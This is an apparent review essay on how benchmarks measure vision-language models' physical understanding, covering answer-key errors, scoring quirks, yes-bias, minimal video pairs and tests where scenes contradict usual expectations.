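Answer keys contain mistakes. Piercy and colleagues hired a company whose 34 annotators answered all the LVBench questions again. After dropping 19 unanswerable questions, the annotators changed the answer key for 313 of the remaining 1,530, or 20.5%. One question listed "RACE TO RESCUE" as two of its four options, but the key accepted only one.

The corrections affected scores less than that percentage suggests. Gemini rose from 84.1% to 84.9%, and the Gaia agent from 82.2% to 86.3%. The annotators rewrote the answer's text for 219 of the 313 questions and chose a different existing option for the other 94, so many of the original answers were probably close enough for a model to pick the right letter.

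Scoring software can distort a score more than a faulty answer key. The official scorer for QBench-Video accepts only a bare letter, so it rejects "(A)". In a run without video, the official scorer gave Gemini 17.3%, less than half of what random guessing would earn. A scorer that accepted the brackets gave the same answers 50.8%.

The largest corrections come from textbook physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a study led from Yale University, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists to check answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. The problems were all text-only and ranged from undergraduate exercises to research-level questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 502 questions from four of the benchmarks, and 250 of its answers were originally marked wrong. The reviewers found a defective question or answer key in 143 of those cases, a marking error in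 95 and an error by the model in 12.

In one of the marking errors, a rope holds together three identical balls of weight P, and a fourth ball of the same weight rests on top of them. The model gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 shows. The marking software compared how the two formulas were written and gave the model no credit.

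However, the method favours the model in two ways. On these four benchmarks, the reviewers checked only rejected answers, so they could find correct answers marked wrong but would miss wrong answers marked correct. They also deleted the defective questions, all of which the model had failed in the run they checked. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, the score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of the remaining 116. The original score amounts to about 96 correct answers, which is 83% of 116, so the deletions alone could explain the rise.

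The result therefore depends on whether the deleted questions were defective. The reviewers were physics PhD students who received a preliminary review written by AI, and pairs of them disagreed on 56 of the 196 cases they both judged. A third review settled each dispute. But at least one reviewer blamed the model in only 22 of those disputes, so even if all 22 had been decided against the model, it would have made at most 34 real errors in 250.

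The few real errors often had more to do with following the question than with the physics. In a problem about light passing through two slits, all four of the model's attempts used the wavelength that the question excluded, though the rest of the derivation was sound.

These findings apply to textbook physics problems whose answers are formulas. Yes/no questions about a video have no formulas for the software to parse incorrectly, but their answer keys can still be wrong.

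### The habit of saying yes

As with IntPhys 2, a model can score 50% on a balanced test by always saying the event is possible. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *PhysMRV* that several models came close to doing this on GRASP's plausibility questions. Qwen3-VL scored 48.4% overall but identified only 2.2% of the impossible events, and InternVL3.5-8B scored 49.7% but identified only 1.3%.

A strong habit like this could hide some real ability. Psychologists separate habit from ability with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

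d′ = z(share of impossible events flagged) − z(share of possible events flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of event apart has a d′ of 0, however often it answers yes.

Suppose a cautious model flags 10% of the impossible events and 5% of the possible ones. Its accuracy is 52.5% and its d′ is about 0.36. With a new prompt, it flags 60% and 45%. Its accuracy rises to 57.5%, but its d′ is only about 0.38. The model distinguishes the events about as well as before, so the first accuracy figure understated its ability.

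The GRASP results show no sign of hidden ability. If Qwen3-VL caught 2.2% of the impossible events and scored 48.4% overall, it must have flagged about 5.5% of the possible events as impossible, which is a higher rate. By the same calculation, InternVL3.5-8B flagged 1.8% of the possible events and 1.3% of the impossible ones.

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *PhyDetEx*, interpret a similar habit more favourably. They showed a model videos from Impossible Videos with a prompt that didn't mention their source, said they might be AI-generated, or said they definitely were. With each stronger hint, the model caught more of the impossible events but also wrongly flagged more of the possible ones. They conclude that the model has latent physical knowledge but fails to apply it because it assumes that videos are real.

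A model could produce that pattern just by becoming more suspicious, as in the example above. The researchers also point out that their test contained a shortcut. All the possible videos were real recordings and all the impossible ones were generated, so a model could do well by recognising the look of generated video. The model's explanations of what was wrong also became more accurate, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

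A model's "yes" can contradict its own description. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) gives an example in which a model was asked whether an image showed a normal scene. The model answered yes, but described the scene as unconventional in its explanation. When the researchers reduced the weight that the model's later layers gave to its standing instructions, the answer changed to no, and the explanation still described the scene as unusual. Anyone who recorded only the first answer would have concluded that the model had missed what was odd about the picture.

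### Wording and room to answer

Rewording a question usually affects models' answers less than changing what it asks. In a test reported in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), models answered a question about an object's colour in eight wordings. Three models gave the same answer as for the original wording 94% of the time on average, but a larger one, InternVL-26B, did so only about 80% of the time. In a question about size, replacing the original wording with "Which is smaller?" cut agreement to between 48% and 54%, about what guessing would give. *PARC* (2025) similarly found that models handled simple rephrasing better than changes to the expected answer, such as swapping a word for its opposite.

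*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) describes models trained to judge whether a tower of blocks would stand. Four new wordings of the question barely changed their results on 1,000 images.

Switching between multiple choice and free answers can change how a model gets from the image to its answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced the route that information takes inside a model. Paraphrasing the question left the main route unchanged, but switching the answer format changed it when the task was to recognise an object. A model's multiple-choice and free-answer scores may therefore measure partly different processes.

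The length allowed for an answer can also determine the score. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *New Evidence, Same Choice*, gave six older open models problems about sliding blocks, bouncing objects and masses on springs. In one condition, the text supplied every physical value and the models had 16 tokens to reply with an option code. Pixtral scored 0.1% because it usually began a derivation and ran out of tokens. When it was allowed up to 256 tokens and asked to show brief working, it scored 45.5%.

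The 0.1% clearly doesn't measure Pixtral's understanding of physics, but 45.5% on yes/no questions is no evidence of ability either. The extra space also didn't help every model, since Qwen2.5-VL 32B fell from 50.4% to 33.8%. In the study's main task, in which a model decides whether it needs another measurement, writing out the readings from the image raised the accuracy of four models by 9 to 14 points and lowered Pixtral's by 36. A researcher who uses one prompt for all models is therefore likely to favour some of them.

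### One try or sixteen

Most benchmarks record one answer to each question, so they can't show whether a model would give the same answer again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this by having eighteen models answer each of 544 questions six times. The questions are easy for people and are arranged in 136 families of four close variants. The questions in 79 of the families include an image.

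Their strictest measure is the probability that a model gets 16 answers right, four for each variant in a family. If c of the six recorded answers to a variant are right, the probability that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. With five right answers out of six, this is 5 ÷ 15 = ⅓. Multiplying the figures for the four variants gives the family's score, so one slip in 24 answers lowers that score from 1 to ⅓.

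The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on the strict measure, which requires 16 right answers in a row. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure. If its errors had been spread at random, its strict score would have been only about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time.

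Other models were less predictable. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. A single-try score of 80% on a physics benchmark could likewise mean that a model always solves 80% of the problems, or that it solves each problem 80% of the time.

These figures overstate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Only four of the families test everyday physics. People had one try at one question from each family and got about 91% right, so there is no human figure comparable to the 85.8%.

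### What a failed question shows

Linguists and psychologists distinguish what someone is able to do (competence) from what they do on a particular occasion (performance). A person who makes a slip of the tongue still knows the language. Kelly and colleagues argue that leading models rarely fail easy questions for lack of competence. In every family, each of the top five models almost certainly gets at least one of 16 answers right. Failing one variant also barely predicts failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the strict measure and would have scored 77.4% if its failures on the four variants had been unrelated.

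Getting at least one answer right out of 16 is weak evidence, since coin tosses on yes/no questions would do that 99.998% of the time. The lack of connection between variants is stronger evidence, but it has another possible explanation, because different models tend to fail the same variant. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together had only 11. It probably requires an ability that the others don't, and the models may lack it.

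A wrong answer shows that the model failed in that format on that occasion, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on it. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, researchers need to see it fail across several attempts, with a checked answer key, a marker that accepts equivalent answers and enough room to work through the problem. Even then, the model may hold relevant information internally that it does not use in its answers.

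A better score in a new format does not prove that the model had the ability all along. Suppose a rolling ball falls off a short table but stops before the edge of a longer one, and a model says that it falls off both. A researcher adds "remember that the ball may stop" to the prompt, and the model now correctly says that the ball stops on the longer table. If it also starts to say that the ball stops on the shorter table, the hint has only replaced one fixed answer with another. The hint has brought out an ability only if the model gets both tables right.

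## How do paired examples cancel out prior expectations?

A ball that rolls off one table but stops before the edge of a slightly longer one makes a minimal pair: two nearly identical scenes, called twins, with the same question and opposite answers. A test built from such pairs works like this:

1. The model watches one twin and answers the question, for instance "Does the ball fall off?"
2. Separately, it watches the other twin and answers the same question.
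3. It earns credit only if both answers are right.

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs that earn credit. Both twins have identical wording, so the wording pushes the model toward the same answer for each. The same is true of everything the two videos share, such as the ball, the table and the room. A model that relies only on these things gives the same answer twice, and that answer must be wrong for one of the twins. The model still has its language prior, but that prior alone can't earn credit.

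### From clipart to contrast sets

*Yin and Yang* (2015) applied the idea to yes/no questions about clipart scenes. The researchers added scenes until the answer to nearly every question was "yes" for one picture and "no" for a closely related one.

Photographs are harder to rearrange, so Goyal, Khot and colleagues (*Making the V in VQA Matter*, 2016) searched for a partner for each one when they built VQA v2, the second version of the VQA collection. Software found the 24 most similar photographs, and a worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer went into the answer key. Workers found no suitable partner for 22% of the questions. In about 9% of the pairs, the new answer was the same as the old one.

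Pairing balances the answers for each question separately. Keeping equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall would have been much simpler, but it would not have removed the prior. In the original collection, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions that began "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of questions that began "Is the man standing". A model could exploit both patterns even if the whole set had equal numbers of each answer.

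Systems trained on the original collection did worse on the balanced one. A system that received only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%, and the best system with access to the photographs fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. The question-only system still scored 41.4% because the main VQA v2 score counts each photograph separately, so a guess made without seeing the photographs can still be right for one of the pair. One system that scored about 50% on single questions answered correctly for both photographs in only 13.5% of pairs, and it gave identical answers to both in 59.9%. Training it on the balanced collection raised the share of pairs it got fully right to only 17.7%.

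*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language tests in general. The creators of existing datasets made small changes to test items by hand, usually changing the correct answer. An item and its altered versions form a contrast set, which shows where a model's answers switch. The short and the longer table would form such a set.

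### Minimal Video Pairs

*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) introduced Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), the best-known physics test of this kind. MVP has about 55,000 items from nine existing video sources. The counts below come from the *minimal_video_pairs* page on Hugging Face, where researchers can download the questions.

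| Part of MVP | Sources | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots moving objects | Language Table | 25,796 | 47% |
| People handling objects | Perception Test, Something-Something V2 | 14,046 | 26% |
| Intuitive physics and collisions | IntPhys, InfLevel, GRASP, CLEVRER | 12,220 | 22% |
| Order of events | STAR, Vinoground | 2,766 | 5% |

Less than a quarter of MVP is intuitive physics in the narrow sense, and almost half comes from a single collection of robot videos. In a smaller official version for quicker testing, intuitive physics makes up 47% of the 18,416 items, so scores on the two versions are hard to compare.

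Software paired the videos, according to *Leaderboard*, where Meta's AI research lab, FAIR, tracks results on MVP and two of its other benchmarks. Automation makes a test of this size practical, but it may leave cues to the answer. Pairing cancels only what the two videos have in common. If they come from separate recordings, they may also differ in the lighting or in where a hand starts. If one of those differences tends to go with one answer across many pairs, a model trained on similar clips could learn to use it.

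When MVP came out, people scored 92.9% on its pairs and the best open model scored 40.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, because getting a pair right means answering a two-option question correctly twice.

Open models have improved only a little since then. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a range of them under the same conditions, with 32 frames of each video. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pair accuracy was 29.9% for VideoLLaMA3, 38.8% for InternVL3.5, 41.8% for Qwen3-VL, 43.4% for Molmo2 and 49.0% for PLM. PLM dates from April 2025, two months before MVP's release, so some of the difference between 40.2% and 49.0% probably comes from the test conditions rather than newer models. The comparison leaves out the leading commercial systems, which did far better than open models on the video questions that remained after the *Video-Index* audit.

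### What a pair accuracy of 40% means

Two very different models can have the same pair accuracy. Suppose a model really can tell the twins apart in some share t of the pairs, and flips a coin for each answer in the rest. It gets all of the first group right and a quarter of the second:

t + (1 − t)/4 = 0.402, so t = 0.152 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.20

Now suppose the model never guesses at random. When it can't tell the twins apart, it relies on its prior and gives the same answer to both. It scores zero on those pairs, so t must be 0.402.

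| Behaviour | Single answers right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives both twins the same answer | 50% | 0% |
| Always flips a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Tells 20% of pairs apart, flips coins on the rest | 60% | 40% |
| Tells 40% of pairs apart, repeats itself on the rest | 70% | 40% |

So 40.2% could mean that the model tells a fifth of the pairs apart, or twice as many. The middle column settles the question, which is a good reason to publish accuracy on single answers alongside pair accuracy. A short formula does the same job. Coin flips produce as many pairs with both answers wrong as pairs with both answers right, and repeated answers produce neither. Therefore

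t = (share of pairs with both right) − (share of pairs with both wrong)

This assumes that the model doesn't reliably get some pairs backwards, for instance by confusing left with right.

Real models seem to repeat the same answer across a pair more often than they guess at random. Kim and colleagues made faster and slower copies of video clips and asked a model about the speed. The model, trained in the usual way on captions and questions, gave the same answer to a clip and its altered copy 89% of the time. If models behave similarly on MVP, the true share for a model that scores 40.2% is closer to 40% than to 20%.

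Repetition can also make pair accuracy hide some of a model's ability. The cautious model in the d′ example flagged 10% of impossible events and 5% of possible ones. If its two answers were independent, it would get both twins right in only 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs, well below the 25% expected by chance. With the prompt that made it flag 60% and 45%, it would get 0.60 × 0.55 = 33%, although its d′ hardly changed. A pair accuracy below 25% is a sign that the model has a strong habit of repeating the same answer, and doesn't by itself show that it can't tell the twins apart.

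A missed pair doesn't show which step failed. The two videos may differ by 15 centimetres of table or by a moment of contact that falls between two sampled frames. The human score shows that people can see the differences in the videos, but a model that receives 32 compressed frames may not get that detail. In that case it fails because of its visual input and may still understand the physics.

Answering both examples in a pair correctly is stronger evidence, but it still doesn't show how the model reached its answers. For example, a model that has learned "lip means it stays" passes a pair in which one table has a raised lip. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, lists minimal pairs as a way to rule out answers based on appearance alone, and lists text-only, single-frame and shuffled tests for other shortcuts.

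### Pairs that change only the wording

Some benchmarks use "pair" differently. *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) keeps the video and question the same and changes only the answer options. People wrote questions about first-person videos of sports, cooking and bicycle repair, such as what will happen next or what would have happened if something had been different. Each question has five options. A language model reworded the four wrong ones, for example changing "move backward to create space" to "retreat to gain distance", and software shuffled the order. A model gets credit only if it picks the right option in both versions.

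These pairs catch a model that favours the first option or is confused by rewording. They don't cancel out prior expectations, because the correct answer is the same in both versions. If the correct answer is that a player runs forward to strike an approaching ball, as players usually do, a model can get both versions right without watching the video.

Foss and colleagues handled the prior in a separate step. They gave both versions of each question to a text-only language model and deleted the questions it got right both times, about 39% of the total. Because this filter requires two correct answers, it wastes fewer questions than B-Clean, which deletes any question a model can answer blind. With five options, luck alone removes 1 in 25 questions under this filter, compared with about half under B-Clean with three models.

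On the final 793 pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.7% and people scored 84.8%. The gap was widest on questions about what happens next, where Gemini scored 45.2% and people scored 83.5%. However, no person saw both versions of a question, so the human score is probably not a pair accuracy in the same sense as Gemini's. Models scored 10 to 12 points higher on single versions, which would bring Gemini to about 73% and halve the gap. The researchers also dropped the 14% of items on which people's most common answer was not the official one, which would raise the human score. They acknowledge that a strong model or a person can answer some questions from a single frame, because the end of a clip often makes it clear what comes next.

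### Training on twins

If twins expose a model's reliance on priors, training on them might reduce it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Priors to Perception* with 828 video pairs called PriorPair. In each pair, one video shows the expected event and its twin shows something impossible, such as a campfire that burns underwater, or something possible but unexpected, such as a ball that rolls past a row of dominoes without touching them. Experts made the second video by editing the first or by prompting a video generator, and three experts reviewed each pair.

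The researchers trained two open models on 660 pairs and kept 168 for testing. The models learned to write down what they observed, then the physical explanation, then the verdict. The software processed both twins of a pair in the same update.

The pair accuracy of one model, InternVL2.5, rose from 13.1% to 45.8% after training. Before training, it got both answers right in 22 pairs, one right in 144 and neither right in 2. Afterwards, the counts were 77, 86 and 5. By the formula above, the share of pairs it could really tell apart rose from 12% to 43%. A mere shift toward calling more examples implausible would not have produced this large gain.

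Matching the twins seems to have mattered less than the method's name suggests. When the researchers trained the model on random pairs from the same category, such as a normal clip of one scene with an impossible clip of another, it scored 42.9%. That differs from the score with matched twins by five test pairs out of 168, which could easily be chance. Training without any pairing gave 36.3%, and leaving out the written reasoning as well gave 29.2%.

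The gains were also mostly limited to material similar to the training data. After training only on the possible-but-unexpected pairs, the model got 1.6% of the impossible-event pairs right, down from 5.5% without training. Results were similar on IntPhys 2, which groups its possible and impossible clips in sets of four.

| Model | Possible clips right | Impossible clips right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
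| InternVL2.5, before | 93.5% | 6.9% | 50.2% |
| InternVL2.5, after | 45.5% | 56.7% | 51.1% |
| VideoLLaMA3, before | 80.2% | 17.8% | 49.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3, after | 54.7% | 49.8% | 52.3% |

The reduction in bias does carry over to another benchmark, as Zhao and colleagues say, since neither model still answers "possible" nearly all the time. But the models' ability to tell the clips apart hardly changed. The percentages correspond to 506 clips of each kind, and with that many clips, random guessing would score between about 47% and 53% in 19 tests out of 20. All four overall scores are in that range. On Video-MME, the general video benchmark, accuracy changed by less than a point, so the training did little or no harm there.

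One possible reason for the poor transfer is that the unexpected twin in PriorPair is always the edited or generated one. The reviewers looked for unintended visual cues, but a model might still pick up traces of editing that people don't notice, and IntPhys 2 has no such traces. Another possible reason is that 660 pairs are too few.

Kim and colleagues used far more material and got better transfer. They connected a language model to V-JEPA, a video model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos and doesn't produce text. They used software to make about 509,000 training items by altering public videos in ways that determine the answer. For example, a clip of someone opening a rice cooker, played backwards, shows it closing, and two copies of a clip at different speeds can be used for a question about which is faster. These items made up about 6% of the training data, and the rest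 was ordinary captions and questions.

The resulting models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reached a pair accuracy of 58.1% on MVP, 9 points above PLM and 35 below people. Meta had reported 44.5% and 43.2% for its own systems, which joined V-JEPA encoders to a language model and were trained on many more captions and questions. The training data differed in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the altered videos. In a controlled comparison with a smaller model, adding the altered videos raised the average of twelve benchmark scores from 61.5 to 66.0.

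True twins did help here. Kim and colleagues trained two more models on the same number of items of each type. One never saw a scene more than once, while the other saw scenes repeated with different answers. On speed ratios absent from the training data, the model trained on twins got both videos of a pair right 96.7% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the other model.

It is harder to say how much of this is physical understanding. The training clips include 66,000 items in which a simulated object vanishes or jumps to another place, along with videos from Something-Something V2 and CLEVRER, which are also sources for MVP. Kim and colleagues took their clips from the training portions of the public datasets, which guards against repeated test items but not against familiarity with the style. The largest gain they report was 62.9 points in accuracy on speed questions about natural videos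 from another benchmark, TOMATO. Many of the altered clips varied speed. A model that has learned to judge speed has one of the quantities it needs to predict whether a ball will reach the edge, but it still has to work out what the ball will do there.

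## What do models say when the scene contradicts what usually happens?

A model that answers from what usually happens will get one of the two videos in a minimal pair wrong. It will get every counter-prior item wrong, because the correct answer always contradicts what usually happens. A mild example is a ball that rolls towards the edge of a table and stops short, and an extreme one is a ball that rolls off the edge and hangs in the air.

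Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions about scenes that contradict what usually happens. A model that relies on the image gets nearly all of them right, one that guesses at random gets about 50, and one that answers according to what usually happens gets close to none. A score well below chance is more informative here than on an ordinary test because random guessing can't produce it.

As with the Impossible Videos questions, a model can use the answer options to guess correctly without using the scene. If every scene in the test is strange, always picking the stranger answer gets a perfect score.

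### Pictures with the roles reversed

*Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAIT, a set of 400 pictures. The researchers used a language model to write ordinary sentences about one participant acting on another, swapped the two participants, and had an image generator draw the result, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. The model under test sees the picture and chooses between the ordinary caption and the swapped one, so random guessing would score 50%. Five people chose correctly 94.8% of the time and took less than four seconds on average.

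Four closed models scored between 80.5% (GPT-5.4) and 89.3% (Grok 4.3). Eight open models that had to answer immediately scored between 32.8% and 47.5%. With 400 questions, random guessing would score between about 45% and 55% in 19 tests out of 20, and seven of the eight open models fell below that range. Those seven chose the ordinary caption more often than random guessing would, although Ling and colleagues describe the open models' scores as chance level.

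Reasoning before answering helped some models a lot. Qwen3-VL 8B's score rose from 38.0% to 64.3% when prompted to give a short analysis first, though each answer took nine times as long. Six open models trained to reason scored between 54.5% and 68.3%.

But reasoning also sometimes led models to reject what they had seen. One picture showed a toy mouse swatting a cat. Gemma 3 called this "physically impossible" for a toy and chose the caption in which the cat swats the toy. InternVL-3.5 noted that a little boy was slightly ahead of the woman holding his hand, but remarked that parents typically lead and decided that she was guiding him. For a picture of a girl pulling her father's bicycle by a rope, the same model concluded that the unusual caption was correct, then gave the letter of the other one. In a sample of 200 errors, Ling and colleagues found that models rejected a scene as impossible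 more often when they reasoned.

Some of these pictures are ambiguous (who is guiding whom when two people run hand in hand?), but the human score suggests that most are clear.

CAIT contains no ordinary scenes, so a model could score well by always picking the stranger caption. This matters most when judging the proposed remedies. Qwen3-VL 8B reached 75.0% with a longer prompt that included an instruction to consider uncommon possibilities, which is a hint when every scene is uncommon. Training on 240 of the scenes raised another model from 42.5% to 57.5% on the other 160, but it may have learned to prefer odd captions rather than to use the images.

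CAIT is also only partly about physics. In 38 of its 400 scenes, an inanimate object acts by itself, and the others reverse the roles of people and animals.

### Collisions under altered laws

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, changed the laws of physics in simulated collisions between coloured blocks, cylinders and balls. Their software overrode the simulator at the moment of impact. In one altered world, a moving object hits a resting object of the same mass and continues at full speed, whereas a real one would stop and pass its motion on. In another, red objects pass through everything and the rest behave normally.

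Each test has three steps:

1. The model watches three demonstration clips from the altered world.
2. It receives the first frame of a new clip and a description of the collision that is about to happen.
3. It chooses from four options, for example that the object's velocity increases, decreases, doesn't change or can't be determined. Chance is 25%.

The experiment had two versions. In the first, each demonstration included a question and its correct answer. In the second, it included only the clip and a random letter to show the format. The table gives the results for Qwen2-VL, the best of 13 open models in the first version.

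| What happens in the clips | Clips with worked answers | Clips alone |
|---|---|---|
| The moving object keeps its full speed | 94.6% | 3.8% |
| Red objects pass through others | 92.6% | 3.0% |
| Hitting a wall speeds up vertical motion | 99.8% | 45.5% |
| The object takes on the look of the one it hits | 87.2% | 46.6% |
| A small, heavy object deflects a large, light one | 15.1% | 7.1% |

The first column looks like rapid learning of a new law. The second suggests that the model copied the pattern of the worked answers, since every question in a given world follows the same logic. Sreekumar and Boddeti confirmed this by replacing the demonstration clips with frames from random videos while keeping the worked answers. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87% of the combinations of model and altered world.

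With clips alone, the model scored 3.8%, far below chance, so it was predicting the outcome that real physics would give, not getting confused by the random letters. People could learn from the clips. Ten volunteers, who saw no text and only a single clip for most of the worlds, scored above 90% in many of them, although each person answered only one question per world.

The collision in the last row obeys the laws of physics, since a large object bounces off a smaller one that is much heavier. The question also states which object has more mass. Qwen2-VL still failed, apparently because it based its answer on size instead of mass.

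The researchers also found that several models did better in an altered world where objects spin after a head-on collision than in the realistic version, because these models already predicted by default, wrongly, that objects would spin. A counter-prior item has to contradict the model's default prediction, which may differ from what the researcher expects.

The study's five closed models, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2 generations, did no better overall. Gemini 2 Flash scored 70.8% on the full-speed rule but only 10.7% on the rule for red objects. Nobody has reported results for the leading models of 2026.

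### Replacing a measurement with a false one

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) deals with numerical expectations. It has 3,355 questions about 569 short videos, and each question asks for a size, a speed or an acceleration. Video from a single camera isn't enough to work these out, because a toy car close to the lens may look the same as a real one further away. Each question therefore gives one real-world quantity to set the scale.

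In one example, a yellow car drives across the picture, and the question gives its length as 5.67 metres. In the frame, the car is 135 pixels long and 58 pixels wide. Each pixel therefore covers 5.67 ÷ 135 = 0.042 metres, and the car is 58 × 0.042 ≈ 2.44 metres wide. At that scale, if the car moved 50 pixels in half a second, its speed would be 100 × 0.042 = 4.2 metres per second.

Answers earn partial credit, a tenth of a point for each of ten error tolerances they meet, from 90% down to 5%. A guess can therefore score well. A model that ignored the video and said that cars are about 2 metres wide would be 18% off and score 0.8.

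Li and colleagues tested whether models use the quantity they are given by multiplying it by factors between 0.001 and 700 in 161 of the questions. If the text now states that the car is 5,670 metres long, the correct width is 2,440 metres. They also ran the same questions with the true quantity and no video.

| Model | Video, true quantity | No video, true quantity | Video, false quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
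| GPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly rely on memorised knowledge. When the quantity is false, scores for the 21 models they list fall by between 13% (GPT-5) and 77% (Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft). This contradicts their claim that scores fall by 80% for most models.

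The scores in the last column also show that models don't completely ignore the supplied number. A model that answered every question perfectly for the true quantity and ignored the false one would score a tenth of a point when the factor is 5 and nothing for the other nine factors, an average of 1%. The actual scores are 15 to 34 times as high.

Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, measured this partial use directly. They asked eight models 159 QuantiPhy questions, multiplied the supplied quantities by factors from 0.01 to 100, and calculated a response slope for each question:

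slope = change in log(answer) ÷ change in log(supplied quantity)

A slope of 1 means that the answer grows in proportion to the supplied quantity, and 0 means that it doesn't change. The models' median slopes ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. At a slope of 0.7, when the supplied length grows tenfold, the answer grows about fivefold (10^0.7 ≈ 5). The median slope across the models was lowest on internet footage (0.42) and highest on clips with the background removed (0.93). That fits the idea that expectations have more influence when the model can recognise the scene.

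A good slope doesn't prove that a model used the video or measured accurately. When GPT-5.1 was told that the car was 5,670 metres long, it called this implausible, stopped measuring and used a typical ratio of car width to car length, yet its answer scored about 0.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest slope of the eight models, 0.94, but the second-lowest accuracy with the true quantities, 29.5%.

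Tan and colleagues also checked whether Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL 8B knew the relevant physics. They asked both models by what factor an outcome would change if one property of a simulated scene changed. For instance, a sliding block's stopping distance doesn't depend on its mass, so the factor is 1. Both models correctly answered all 87 questions where the factor was 1. But when the researchers asked for the distance in metres before and after the change, the two answers differed by more than 10% in 95% of cases for Gemini and 77% for Qwen.

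They conclude that the models know the laws but don't apply them when they have to measure. But part of the difference may come from unstable answers. When Tan and colleagues rewrote a length of 1 cm as 10 mm, which doesn't change the problem, at least 40% of the answers changed by more than a factor of two.

A model can also give the usual value when the video shows something different. In a simulated scene on a basketball court, the ball accelerated at about 1 metre per second squared. GPT-5.1 answered 9.8, the value for gravity on Earth, and its written reasoning contained no measurements. An accuracy score alone would not reveal this in realistic videos, where 9.8 is often correct. The competition version of the QuantiPhy benchmark (2026) still ranks entries on accuracy alone.

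### Text that contradicts the video

*ChronoPhyBench* tests prediction with pictures as the answer options. In frame selection, a model is given the start of an event and must pick the next frame from three or six candidates. In frame ordering, it must put three or four shuffled frames in order.

Scores on frame selection generally fall when the number of options rises from three to six, and the study presents this as confirmation that many models rely on language priors. But the expected score from random guessing also falls, from 33.3% to 16.7%. Subtracting the chance score, as in the corrected mirage score, and dividing by the difference between a perfect score and chance gives a fairer comparison.

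| Model | Three options | Six options | Three, corrected | Six, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 70.5% | 59% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 68.5% | 63.0% | 53% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 37.5% | 29% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 37.0% | 25.5% | 6% | 11% |
| InternVL-3 38B | 41.0% | 16.0% | 12% | −1% |

After the correction, three of these five models do slightly better with six options, and only InternVL-3 loses its whole advantage over guessing. The raw scores fall mostly as an arithmetic effect of adding options, so the fall isn't evidence about language. The table does show a wide gap between the best closed models and the open ones, which barely beat guessing.

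GPT-5.5 is worse at ordering four frames than three, even after correcting for chance. It got 72.0% of the three-frame sequences right and 40.5% of the four-frame ones, where guessing would get 16.7% and 4.2%. Correcting for chance gives 66% and 38%. Some of that drop comes from the marking, because one misplaced frame makes the whole sequence wrong and four frames give more opportunities for a mistake.

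The study's summary makes the stronger claim that leading closed models often ignore the video and answer from language alone. The supporting figures are in the supplement and come from a separate set of written questions about the videos. Five models answered these questions normally, with the video removed, and with text that contradicted the video, such as a statement that a train moves left when the video shows it moving right.

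| Model | Normal | Video removed | Contradictory text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 97.4% | 93.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 93.6% | 90.0% | 48.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 90.1% | 85.2% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 84.7% | 78.6% | 44.7% |

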